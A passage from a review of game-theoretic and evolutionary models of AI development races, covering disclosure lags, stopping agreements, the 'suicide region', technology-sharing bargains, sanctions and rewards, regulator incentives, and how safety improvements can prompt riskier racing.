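This value rises with the lag L while the hazard is below the upper cutoff. In the example with a hazard of 3 percent, cheating becomes more profitable than pacing once the lag exceeds about 4.8 years. At a hazard of 2.1 percent, just above the lower cutoff, a lag of five months is enough. Firms can sustain pacing at any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, and at no lag if it is below the lower one.

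The limit of 4.8 years is for an industry whose profits grow by a few percent a year. If the rates of growth, risk and discounting were all ten times as high, the limit would be less than six months, so firms would need to learn much sooner what their rivals had built.

Firms that want to pace can therefore benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. The paper suggests placing an outside evaluator inside each company, such as METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. This would shorten the lag, but joint racing would remain an equilibrium however short the lag became. The paper also assumes that systems pose no risk until they are deployed. If an internal system could cause a disaster before release, rivals would also need disclosure to respond to that danger.

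In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study how the visibility of stopping affects a race in which stopping is irreversible and the danger ends as soon as both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which it would want to stop if its rival's technology were frozen. A firm that stops at this point knows its rival will see it and stop too. If news of a stop is delayed, the rival keeps racing in the meantime, which takes customers from the firm that stopped and prolongs the danger for both. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium.

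In their numerical example, where racing leads to disaster after one year on average, this requires an average delay of more than 15 years. Delayed news alone is therefore unlikely to cause endless racing when the technology is that dangerous. It matters more if each firm suspects that the other will never stop.

Such suspicion can make faster news harmful. Suppose each firm in the example thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, two willing firms can still agree to stop on a set date, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be too dangerous. If news arrives somewhat faster, each would rather keep racing until it has that proof, and the agreement fails. The delay must fall below about seven months before a willing firm does better by stopping first and counting on a willing rival to follow.

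Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning suggests that a modest improvement in monitoring could undermine an agreement to stop on a fixed date, while a large improvement could make the agreement unnecessary. They chose the parameters for illustration, so the exact figures mean little.

### Deploying now or waiting to learn

In the models so far, firms that wait learn only what their rivals are doing. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), considers two states whose understanding of a technology improves with time. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. A more capable version is more likely to win the race. A state that deploys a version one level below its knowledge runs a smaller risk than one that deploys the best it can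 build, and at level 3 the technology is completely safe.

A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, the state's enmity, which is less than 1. When the game has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the least risk, so their results describe states that coordinate as well as they can.

In one model, making the most capable version safer can make a disaster more likely. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. If deploying the most capable version available carries a risk above about 20 percent, neither state deploys anything at first. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the cautious version, which has a 5 percent risk. But if the most capable version's risk is below about 17 percent, both states deploy their most capable versions immediately.

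Recalculating from the draft's parameters gives a total chance of disaster of about 4 percent when the best version's risk is 21 percent and the states consider it too dangerous to use. If researchers reduce that risk to 16 percent, the states become willing to use the best version, and the total rises to about 17 percent. Further improvements reduce the total, but even if the best version became as safe as the cautious one, at 5 percent, the total would be slightly above 5 percent, still higher than when the states avoided the best version.

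This effect depends on the states holding back at first. If they are already deploying their best versions, which is more likely when enmity is high, safety improvements reduce the risk. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have avoided partly for fear of errors and accidental escalation. A partial safety improvement might persuade them to use such weapons while much of the danger remained. Researchers could wait to share their results until the improvement is large, or concentrate on a less powerful version that states might use instead.

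The second result is that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader, whereas in Armstrong's model with public capabilities a close race is the most dangerous. A laggard knows less, so any version it can build is riskier for it to deploy than for the leader. In one of the draft's examples, a state at level 1 has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster each time it deploys its best version. At level 2, it can deploy an equally capable version with a 1 percent risk.

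Whether catching up reduces the total risk depends on what the laggard would do otherwise. If enmity is high and the laggard's inferior version has a reasonable chance of winning, the laggard gambles on deploying it, and the leader may deploy sooner to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Catching up then makes both states safer. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is too weak to win, the laggard waits, and catching up increases the danger by giving it something worth deploying. Higher enmity never reduces the risk in these cases.

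An outside country that wanted to reduce the danger might therefore help a desperate laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues are wary of both and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. Their caution seems right, since a country that misjudged the laggard's position could easily increase the danger.

### Why uncertainty may fail to cause delay

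Economists usually expect uncertainty to delay investment. If a firm can build a factory now or later, the option to wait has value because the firm will have saved its money if the market collapses in the meantime. More uncertainty makes this option more valuable. Competition weakens this reason for delay but does not always remove it. In a 2002 model by Weeds, even firms competing for a single patent may all delay investing when the outcome is uncertain enough.

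Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that the option loses its value when both sides would share a catastrophe, since the harm then cancels out of the choice between leading and following, as in the previous section. Suppose a system is worth V to whoever deploys it first, costs I to deploy and works safely with probability π. If it fails, both developers lose D. When the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

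leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I, follower: −(1 − π)D.

Leading is therefore better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where a developer would rather deploy first than let its rival do so, even though deployment has a negative expected value.

With π = 0.8, I = 1 and D = 20, the region runs from V = 1.25 to V = 6.25. At V = 4, the leader's expected payoff is −1.8 and the follower's is −4. Doubling D to 40 would raise the upper limit to 11.25 and leave the lower limit unchanged. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that showed everyone how bad a larger one could be, would not stop the race unless it also led governments to change the payoffs.

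A warning could speed up the race if each developer believes itself to be the more careful one. Leading then has an extra benefit of D multiplied by the difference between the two developers' chances of success, so a developer that fears a disaster more has a stronger reason to lead. In the example, a developer that gives itself an 80 percent chance and its rival 75 percent gains an extra 1 by leading. That covers the cost of deployment, so the developer would want to deploy before its rival even if the system were worth nothing.

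Tan assumes in this comparison that one of the two developers will deploy now. If the rival is willing to wait, a developer at V = 4 can choose between −1.8 now and whatever it can get later. Tan also assumes that safety improves with research time, and in the example nearly twice as much research would raise π from 0.8 to 0.95 and the value of deploying from −1.8 to 1.8. Two developers that trusted each other to wait would therefore both wait. As in the middle region of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, fear can sustain a race in the suicide region, but mutual delay may also be possible.

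Tan's model also does not show how much uncertainty would be needed to restore delay. The value of the system varies randomly over time, but neither threshold includes the size of that variation.

Tan's main remedy is to make the developer that deploys first bear a private cost if its system causes a disaster, for example through strict liability or money held in escrow. This breaks the symmetry because the follower does not pay. But his formula for the required liability gives zero when the winner takes the whole prize, which contradicts his own thresholds, under which the liability would have to equal D, the full loss each side suffers. No company could post collateral on that scale for a global catastrophe, and a court could not collect it afterwards.

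He also doubts that monitoring would be enough. A leader that sees its rival is far behind can take its time over safety, but a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first, as the desperate laggard does in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

If the problem is a desperate laggard, the leader could pay it to drop out. Such a bargain is hard to sustain because the leader has no reason to keep paying once it is far enough ahead. A laggard that expects this will refuse, and one that is paid in full at the start can take the money and resume the race.

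Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary draft, propose an agreement in which the laggard does no research of its own and the leader shares knowledge in return. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both go back to racing. The laggard can always return to the race from the same distance behind, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

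In this model, both states benefit from ordinary AI advances, but each also wants to be first to a breakthrough, transformative AI, and nobody knows how many discoveries away it is. Research by either state sometimes causes accidents that harm both. The agreement guarantees that the leader reaches transformative AI first, gives the laggard new technology without the cost of research, and reduces accidents because only one state is experimenting.

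Whether the two sides agree depends on the gap between them. When ordinary advances bring small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out or accepts the agreement. When they bring larger benefits, the laggard keeps researching no matter how far behind it is, and the leader may share only if the laggard could plausibly overtake it. In the draft's numerical example, a laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race. If it is two behind, both sides accept the agreement. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses because it is confident of winning.

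Higher stakes can make this bargain easier, contrary to the usual expectation. If losing the race to transformative AI would be very bad, the leader has more to fear from a laggard that resumes racing, so it is willing to share even when the laggard is further behind.

Stafford and Trager compare the bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power, partly through the International Atomic Energy Agency. They note that about 40 countries could have built nuclear weapons but only nine have. They acknowledge that military alliances also explain some of this restraint. Critics argue that the civilian help has spread knowledge useful for weapons.

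The same worry applies to AI, perhaps more strongly, because it is harder to separate harmless knowledge from the knowledge a state would need to resume the race. Stafford and Trager assume that technology the leader has already tested carries no risk of accidents for the laggard. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, a laggard that was too weak to compete becomes more dangerous as it gains capability. Sharing also leaves one state pursuing transformative AI alone, with its rival's consent. A laggard might accept that if it expected to live tolerably well under the winner's dominance, but the states most likely to race are those that expect to live badly under it.

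## Models of how safe and unsafe habits spread among developers

The developers in the models so far work out what their rivals will do and choose the best response. Evolutionary game theory assumes much less. Each player in a large population follows a habit, such as always cutting safety, and now and then compares its earnings with another player's and may copy that player. The theory predicts which habits become common, without supposing that anyone foresees how a race will end. In the models below, player i copies player j with probability

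1 / [1 + exp(−β(fⱼ − fᵢ))],

where f is a player's average payoff and β measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. If β is 0.1 and j earns 10 more than i, then i copies j 73 percent of the time. Players also occasionally try a habit at random, so one that has died out can return.

### A race with a private risk

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model on which most of this work builds. Two developers race to complete W steps and win a prize B. In each round, safe development costs c and advances a developer by one step, while unsafe development costs nothing and advances it by s steps, where s is greater than 1. The developers also divide a benefit b in each round, in proportion to their speed. A developer's payoff for one round is:

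| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer safe** | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| **Developer unsafe** | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

A developer that always cuts safety has a probability p of suffering a setback, in which it loses everything it has earned. The setback does not affect its safe rival, unlike the shared disaster risk in earlier sections.

With the paper's usual values of b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, a single round is a Deadlock, because two unsafe developers get 2 each and two safe ones get 1 each. The prize and the setback can change this. If B is 10,000 and W is 100, the average payoffs per round are as follows:

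| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Always unsafe** | 152.4(1 − p) | 77(1 − p) |

Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and split the prize. An unsafe developer facing a safe one finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize. At p = 0.6, the unsafe developer has an expected payoff of 61 against a safe rival and 30.8 against an unsafe one, which makes the race a Prisoner's Dilemma.

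The next table applies the earlier classification of games to this model, assuming the prize is large compared with the benefits of each round.

| Chance of setback | Game | Habit that spreads | Better for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Deadlock | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's Dilemma | Unsafe | Safe |
| 67% to 78% | Stag Hunt | Unsafe | Safe |
| Above 78% | Stag Hunt | Safe | Safe |

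The boundaries are 1 − 1/s, 1 − 1/(2s) and 1 − 1/(3s). Han and colleagues use only the outer two. They call the region below 33 percent the innovation zone, the region above 78 percent the compliance zone, and the region between them the dilemma zone.

Unsafe habits can spread even in a Stag Hunt because copying favors the *risk-dominant* habit, the one that earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe developers. At a setback risk of 70 percent, a safe developer averages 25.8 against such a mix and an unsafe one averages 34.4, so copying favors the unsafe habit even though two safe developers would earn 51 each.

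More competitors make this worse, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team, which then wins. With five teams, the dilemma zone runs from 33 to 94 percent. In Polborn's first model, by contrast, two developers were the most dangerous number.

### When reciprocity helps

In many repeated games, players can sustain cooperation by cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Similarly, a *conditionally safe* developer in this model starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move. This strategy hardly helps when the prize is near, because an unsafe rival gains half a step in the first round, keeps that lead and takes the prize. At p = 0.6, retaliation lowers the unsafe developer's average payoff only from 60.96 to 60.80.

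In a very long race, the prize matters little and developers compete mainly for the benefits of each round. With W = 1,000,000 rounds and no chance that unsafe work is found out, conditional safety spreads once the setback risk exceeds 25 percent, and unconditional safety once it exceeds 64 percent. But two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones only when the risk is above 50 percent, so between 25 and 50 percent developers in the model are too cautious. Han and colleagues conclude that policymakers should encourage risk-taking in that range.

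This conclusion depends on a questionable assumption in the payoff formulas that a conditionally safe developer facing an unsafe rival bears no setback risk, even though it cuts safety in every round after the first. If it bore the same risk as its rival, conditional safety would spread only when that risk exceeded 50 percent, which is also the level at which it starts to benefit the pair. Reciprocity would still help in a long race, but this example would no longer support encouraging risk.

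Detection also matters more in a long race. The full model includes a chance that an unsafe developer is found out and loses that round's benefit. If this chance is one half, even unconditional safety spreads at any level of setback risk.

Reciprocity can preserve bad habits as well as good ones. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, add a developer that starts unsafe and then copies its rival, a habit they say earlier models often left out. Two such developers never become safe. When unsafe work carries a setback risk of up to 10 percent, the most successful habit is always cutting safety. At 60 percent it is starting unsafe and then copying, and at 90 percent it is conditional safety. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the model's predicted rates of unsafe play at low, medium and high risk as 99.2, 98.0 and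 1.9 percent. The change of habit at medium risk therefore makes almost no difference to safety. (The laboratory version of this game comes later.)

### Whether regulation does harm at low risk

In the innovation zone, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, so Han and colleagues argue that enforcing safety there would reduce social welfare. At a setback risk of 30 percent, for example, two unsafe developers average 53.9 per round, compared with 51 for two safe ones.

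That advantage comes almost entirely from averaging over rounds. Two evenly matched developers split the same prize whether they are safe or unsafe. Over the whole race, each safe developer gets 5,100, and each unsafe one gets 5,133 if it avoids a setback. When payoffs are counted per race, cutting safety benefits the pair only if the setback risk is below about 0.65 percent. Unsafe habits would still spread at any risk up to about 66 percent, so nearly all of the innovation zone would become part of the dilemma zone.

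Averaging over rounds makes sense if the developers go straight on to another race for an equally valuable prize, but much less sense for a single race to build a decisive technology. "Social welfare" here also means the developers' average payoff, which leaves out users and everyone else. The warning about harmful regulation is therefore weaker than the paper's other main finding, that unsafe habits can spread even when developers would be better off without them.

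### Sanctions, rewards and promises

Speed decides a short race, so safe developers might influence other developers' behavior by slowing them down or speeding them up. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) considers sanctions that slow down an unsafe rival and rewards that speed up a safe one. A developer could impose a sanction by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, and give a reward by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

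A sanction can work even if it slows the punisher as much as the rival. If it stops both developers completely, the unsafe one no longer wins the prize, and the sanctioning habit has the advantage throughout the dilemma zone. If a sanction slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, safety also spreads in the innovation zone. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, though the objection about averaging applies here too.

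A reward has to add more speed to the recipient than it takes from the giver. If each of two safe developers gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to the other's, both move at 2.5 instead of 1. Rewarding then has the advantage over unsafe development when the risk of a setback is above 44 percent, compared with 78 percent without rewards. But other safe developers can accept rewards without giving any, so rewarding stays rare. It still helps safety spread, because developers that give rewards displace unsafe ones, and safe developers that give none then take over. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high.

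*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who decide before each race whether to promise to be safe. The promise binds only if both developers make it, and only a developer that breaks it can be punished. At low risk, the most common habit is to refuse the promise and openly cut safety. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most common habit is to make the promise, keep it and punish developers that break it. Developers with this habit cut safety themselves if the other side refuses to promise, so a developer can't win easily by refusing.

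An outside institution can punish cheats instead, with similar results. If punishment slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers make the promise and break it. The scheme also requires each side to see what the other did in the previous round. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* showed that cheating can be worthwhile if rivals take long enough to see the breach.

### Unequal developers

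In the basic model, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) place developers on networks where they compete with their neighbors and copy them. Arranging developers on a regular grid changes the results little. But if a few developers, called hubs, have far more connections than the rest, unsafe development becomes much less common in the dilemma zone.

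A safe hub seems more likely than an unsafe one to remain a successful example because it earns more once its neighbors copy it. At a setback risk of 50 percent, an unsafe hub at first earns about 76 from each safe neighbor, but only about 38 from each after they copy it. A safe hub whose neighbors copy it earns 51 from each.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then make some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In a short race, converting a few of these hubs greatly reduces unsafe development elsewhere. In a very long race, converting only the largest hub, which is 0.1 percent of the population, is usually enough to make every developer safe, even where unsafe development would have a higher payoff.

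The case for concentrating regulation on the leading companies depends on hubs earning more simply because they take part in more races. Dividing each developer's payoff by its number of connections gives an outcome close to that of a population without hubs. A leading company would influence other developers' safety habits in this way only if they saw its success and attributed it to its safety practices.

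### Adding regulators and users

The models above assume that rules are enforced. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, treat regulators as a third population, alongside developers and users. Regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not the regulators enforce any rules. Enforcing rules therefore only costs them money, so they stop enforcing them, however severe the penalties for developers are.

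Paying regulators for each unsafe developer they catch can produce a cycle. Enforcement makes developers comply, which leaves regulators with nobody to catch. The regulators then stop enforcing, and unsafe development returns. *Both eyes open* (2023) finds a similar problem with bounties for private regulators, and proposes paying them at all times unless they fail to detect unsafe behavior.

Users can also discipline a regulator with a bad reputation by refusing the AI systems it oversees. In an example from Alalawi and colleagues, adoption is worth 4 to a regulator, so it will pay 0.5 for enforcement to keep its users, but not 5. Expensive safety testing could therefore stop this discipline from working, unless governments helped to pay for the testing.

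In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model users who deal with the same developer repeatedly and decide how often to check its product. Safe and widely used systems emerge only if the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the extra cost of safety and users can afford to check at least occasionally. If users stop checking altogether, developers can pass more risk on to them. News coverage could lower the cost of checking, but *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) finds that coverage fails to sustain safety if it is unreliable or too costly to obtain.

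### Shared danger and deliberate choice

Han and colleagues justify treating risk as private by arguing that AI risks fall more on individual developers and users than climate risks do. That is reasonable for a faulty product that leads to a recall or a lawsuit, but much less so for a system that escapes human control.

The original paper tests a version in which a setback also destroys the safe rival's earnings, and finds almost no change in short races. But that rival earns only 0.6 per round, so it has almost nothing to lose, and no setback in the model can push a developer's earnings below zero. The next table shows a new calculation with an added loss that can make earnings negative. It assumes a 10 percent chance of a setback and an extra loss averaging 1,000 per round. In the shared case, a single disaster affects both developers.

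| Who bears the extra loss | T | R | P | S | Game | Habit that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 137 | 51 | 69 | 0.6 | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| Unsafe developers only | 37 | 51 | −31 | 0.6 | Safety is dominant | Safe |
| Both developers | 37 | 51 | −31 | −99 | Stag Hunt | Unsafe |

As in the RAND model, a shared loss no longer deters a developer once its rival is unsafe. The evolutionary models therefore probably understate how far unsafe habits spread when the danger is a catastrophe that would harm every developer.

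Whether developers copy or deliberate matters most in the shared case. Copying leads them to a payoff of −31 each, though they would get 51 each by staying safe. Two companies that deliberated and trusted each other could agree to stay safe, as in any Stag Hunt. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, careful reasoning and blind copying both lead to unsafe development.

The simulations typically use populations of 100 to about 1,000 developers, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems. Copying also requires many completed races with visible results, which a race for one decisive system would not provide. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully capture the race between AI companies. Evolutionary models probably apply better to routine practices among the many firms that sell AI products, such as how long they test products before release.

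## Whether safety work that improves a system escapes the trade-off

In nearly all the models so far, a developer that spends more on safety ends up with a slower or weaker system. Some safety work instead improves the system. A bank that wants an AI system to answer its customers will pay more for one that follows instructions, keeps account details private and does not invent facts. A developer racing for the bank's business would do this work even if it cared only about winning.

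Anthropic calls a hopeful version of this idea a "race to the top". If one company shows that safer systems sell better, its rivals have to follow, and competition raises standards instead of lowering them. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the idea some formal support. In its model, one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the system gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses money or reputation. An agency that trains its system to make fewer such mistakes has lower costs and can win business from the others. Because part of this gain comes at its competitors' expense, each agency does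 more safety training than would maximize the industry's total profit. If the agencies' services are halfway between unrelated and identical, and doubling the training halves the cost of avoidable accidents, Tsoy's formulas imply that two agencies each do 15 percent more training than the industry's profit-maximizing level, and five each do 53 percent more.

Competition encourages safety here because an accident harms the firm that has it. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, which would harm everyone. With more competitors, each agency would do less training on its own, since it has less business to protect.

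Customers pay only for the safety that benefits them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts both malfunctions and malicious misuse as safety problems. A bank, for example, will pay to prevent malfunctions, but it has little reason to pay to make the system less helpful to someone designing a weapon. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that if alignment (making systems behave as intended) slows the growth of capability, states that value a lead over each other will cut alignment work to the minimum. How far this applies depends on how much safety work slows a developer down, which changes as the developer does more of it.

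### Where useful safety work stops paying for itself

Suppose a developer has a budget of 1 and spends a share s on safety and the rest on capability. Its system's performance is

(1 − s) + 0.6√s.

The second term is the improvement from safety work, which has diminishing returns because the developer first fixes the failures that annoy customers most. The formula is invented for illustration.

With no safety work, performance is 1. It peaks at 1.09 when the safety share s is 0.09, so a developer that cared only about performance would still spend 9 percent of its budget on safety. Beyond that point, each dollar would improve the system more if spent on capability. Performance falls to about 1.03 at a safety share of 30 percent and returns to 1 at 36 percent.

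A developer that spends 30 percent on safety improves its system by doing so, but the system would be better still if the developer cut that share to 9 percent, and in a race it has a reason to do so. Evidence that a safety program improves a product overall therefore does not show that competition will sustain the program. Competition alone would sustain a 30 percent share only if safety work were almost twice as useful, with a coefficient of about 1.1 instead of 0.6.

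Developers that fear a disaster may spend more than 9 percent. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* derives a rule for this choice. A developer should move money from safety to capability only if

(relative fall in its chance of a safe outcome) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < relative loss if its rival wins.

If the developer expects its rival's victory to be worth 60 percent as much as its own, the right side is 0.4. At a safety share of 9 percent, moving a little money out of safety does not raise the developer's chance of winning. No developer would spend a smaller share on safety, and one with any fear of disaster would spend more.

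The next table shows the results of applying the rule to two identical developers that consider losing as bad as a disaster. The winner's system is safe with probability √s, and each developer's chance of winning is proportional to its performance raised to the power m, which measures how decisive the race is.

| Decisiveness (m) | Safety share if safety only costs performance | Chance of disaster | Safety share if safety also improves the system | Chance of disaster |
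|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 29% | 94% | 3% |
| 10 | 9% | 70% | 26% | 49% |
| 100 | 1% | 90% | 11% | 67% |

Useful safety work helps in every row of the table. In the most decisive race shown, it raises safety's share from 1 to 11 percent, but a disaster remains more likely than not. The share never falls below 9 percent, however decisive the race becomes, and at that share the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

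Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that the work customers value also prevents disasters. If the two are separate, a developer that cares only about performance spends 9 percent of its budget on the work customers value and nothing on preventing disasters. For example, training a system to be polite and accurate may do little to stop someone from stealing it, or to reveal whether it behaves well only during tests.

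### When developers spend cheaper safety on performance

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* opens with a scenario in which researchers find a way to make many AI systems behave as intended with little loss of performance. Every developer learns about it, but several years later the systems are as risky as before. The explanation is *risk compensation*, the tendency to take more risk when an activity becomes safer. Risk compensation offsets only part of the benefit of seatbelts and bicycle helmets, but competition between AI developers can eliminate the benefit of safety research. The web app implements a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three colleagues, who wrote a 2022 working paper on the welfare effects of trade-offs between safety and performance.

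A simple calculation, separate from their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose that a system with performance x causes a disaster with probability cx if its developer wins. Two identical developers again consider losing as bad as a disaster, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to xᵐ. In equilibrium, both choose x so that

cx = m/(m + 2).

The left side is the chance of disaster, and it depends only on the decisiveness of the race. If a breakthrough halves c, both developers double their systems' performance and the risk stays the same. Safety improves only if something else limits performance. The next table assumes such a limit, with nobody yet able to build a system with performance above 1.

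| Danger per unit of performance (c) | Performance, m = 1 | Chance of disaster, m = 1 | Performance, m = 4 | Chance of disaster, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 33% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 33% | 1 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 30% | 1 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |

In the less decisive race (m = 1), the developers at first choose weaker systems than they could build. Lowering c from 0.5 to 0.4 only leads them to build stronger ones, and the risk starts to fall once they reach the limit of what they can build. In the more decisive race (m = 4), they are at that limit from the start, so every improvement in safety reduces the risk. Modeling Cooperation likewise concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when developers care little about safety, because such developers already build the strongest systems they can. If developers are choosing weaker systems than they could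 build, only large improvements are sure to help.

A lower c makes each extra unit of performance less dangerous, which encourages developers to add more. An improvement that removes the same amount of risk from every system gives them less reason to add performance. In the example with m = 1 and developers below the limit, removing 10 percentage points of risk from every system lowers the equilibrium risk from 33 to 27 percent, so the developers' response offsets only about a third of the improvement.

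Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would increase total risk, because in its model this requires restrictive assumptions. It also acknowledges that the model ignores that safety research itself might raise the limit on performance. This omission is serious for safety work that makes systems more useful.

A safety improvement raised total risk in the earlier example from Stafford and colleagues, where states must jump between versions of a technology instead of adjusting it gradually. The result also holds when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, and when more than two states compete.

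In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels part of the safety gain. In a model with three racing labs, making safety research 25 percent more productive would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs did not change their speed. But they increase the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66 percent. Across several such improvements, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. Labs slow down to give safety research time to reduce the dangers ahead, and they have less reason to wait when more productive research leaves less danger to reduce. Less productive safety research also makes these labs race faster, because waiting then achieves too little.

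In the model, a rule that raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. The labs respond by using all their remaining computing power for capability research and leaving none for customers. They lose nothing by doing this because the model does not count revenue from customers before the race ends. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably move less computing power from customers to capability research.

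Developers may also trade some of a performance gain for safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a developer that is in a hurry but weighs safety against usefulness reasonably. It argues that capability research leads such a developer to give up more usefulness for safety if usefulness has diminishing returns. A company whose system is already good enough to sell well gains less from making it slightly better, so it can more easily give up some usefulness. This argument is weaker in a decisive race, where a slight improvement may determine who wins.

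### Cheaper computing and the safety tax

Jensen and colleagues ask how the price of computing power affects safety. Developers buy computing power and divide it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ). In their model,

performance p = B × Xₚ^β, and odds of safety = A × Xₛ^α / p^θ.

Odds of 4 mean a system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and α and β measure how quickly each improves with more computing power. The safety tax, θ, measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises.

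When developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if it is above. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer whose odds of a safe outcome are 4 to 1, or 80 percent, doubles its spending on both kinds of work. Its chance of a safe outcome rises to 85 percent if θ is 0, stays the same if θ is 1, and falls to 74 percent if θ is 2. A subsidy for computing power could therefore make AI safer or more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues checked this result and the ones below numerically for many sets of values but did not prove them.

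They suggest that θ may be low or even negative if only safe systems sell. A negative θ means that better performance makes a system easier to make safe. If θ is −1 and α equals β, a developer that cared only about safety would still spend half its computing power on performance. But the "race to the top" argument requires safety work to improve performance, and their performance formula does not include that effect. A negative θ therefore makes racing less dangerous but gives a developer that wants only to win no reason to spend money on safety.

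A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily small, because the developer's rivals can no longer compete and it has little reason to spend its cheap computing power on performance. This assumes that the developer values performance only as a way to win. Smaller subsidies can do harm, particularly when the safety tax is high.

When only the winner can cause a disaster, a moderate subsidy improves safety more if it goes to the more productive developer, unless θ is below −1. The subsidy widens that developer's lead, which lets it be more careful. It is also often better to subsidize the developer that fears a disaster less. If the more fearful developer gets the money, its rival cuts safety to keep up, and the subsidized developer's extra care may not make up for this.

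### Lower risk and the reason for restraint

The analysis so far has assumed that developers race whatever the risk. If they might hold back instead, safety research can do harm by removing their reason for restraint. In the LessWrong model of shared disaster risk, if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only when the chance of disaster is above 10 percent. The next table shows the effect of reducing that chance from 15 to 5 percent, with the value of winning set to 1.

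| Chance of disaster | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.5 | 0 | −1.35 | −2.2 | Coordination game |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's Dilemma |

If both players would have raced anyway, the research cuts the chance of disaster by two thirds. If both would have held back, it raises that chance from 0 to 5 percent. Overall, the research lowers the risk unless the probability that both would have held back was above two thirds. If the research instead lowered the risk to 1 percent, it would do harm only if that probability was above 93 percent.

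Small improvements are more worrying. If the risk falls from 15 to 11 percent, the race is still a coordination game, but each side must be 90 percent confident that the other will show restraint, up from 63 percent, before restraint is its own best choice. An improvement of this size that ends a fragile agreement does harm if the agreement had more than a 27 percent chance of holding. A government that has a fragile agreement should therefore expect safety research to strain that agreement. Where there is no agreement and little prospect of one, the research is much more likely to help.

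These calculations include only the danger. If safe AI also gave each side a benefit of 1 whoever won, mutual racing would be worth −0.5 to each at a 15 percent risk and 0.5 at a 5 percent risk. At the lower risk, both sides would be better off racing than holding back, although outsiders might disagree.

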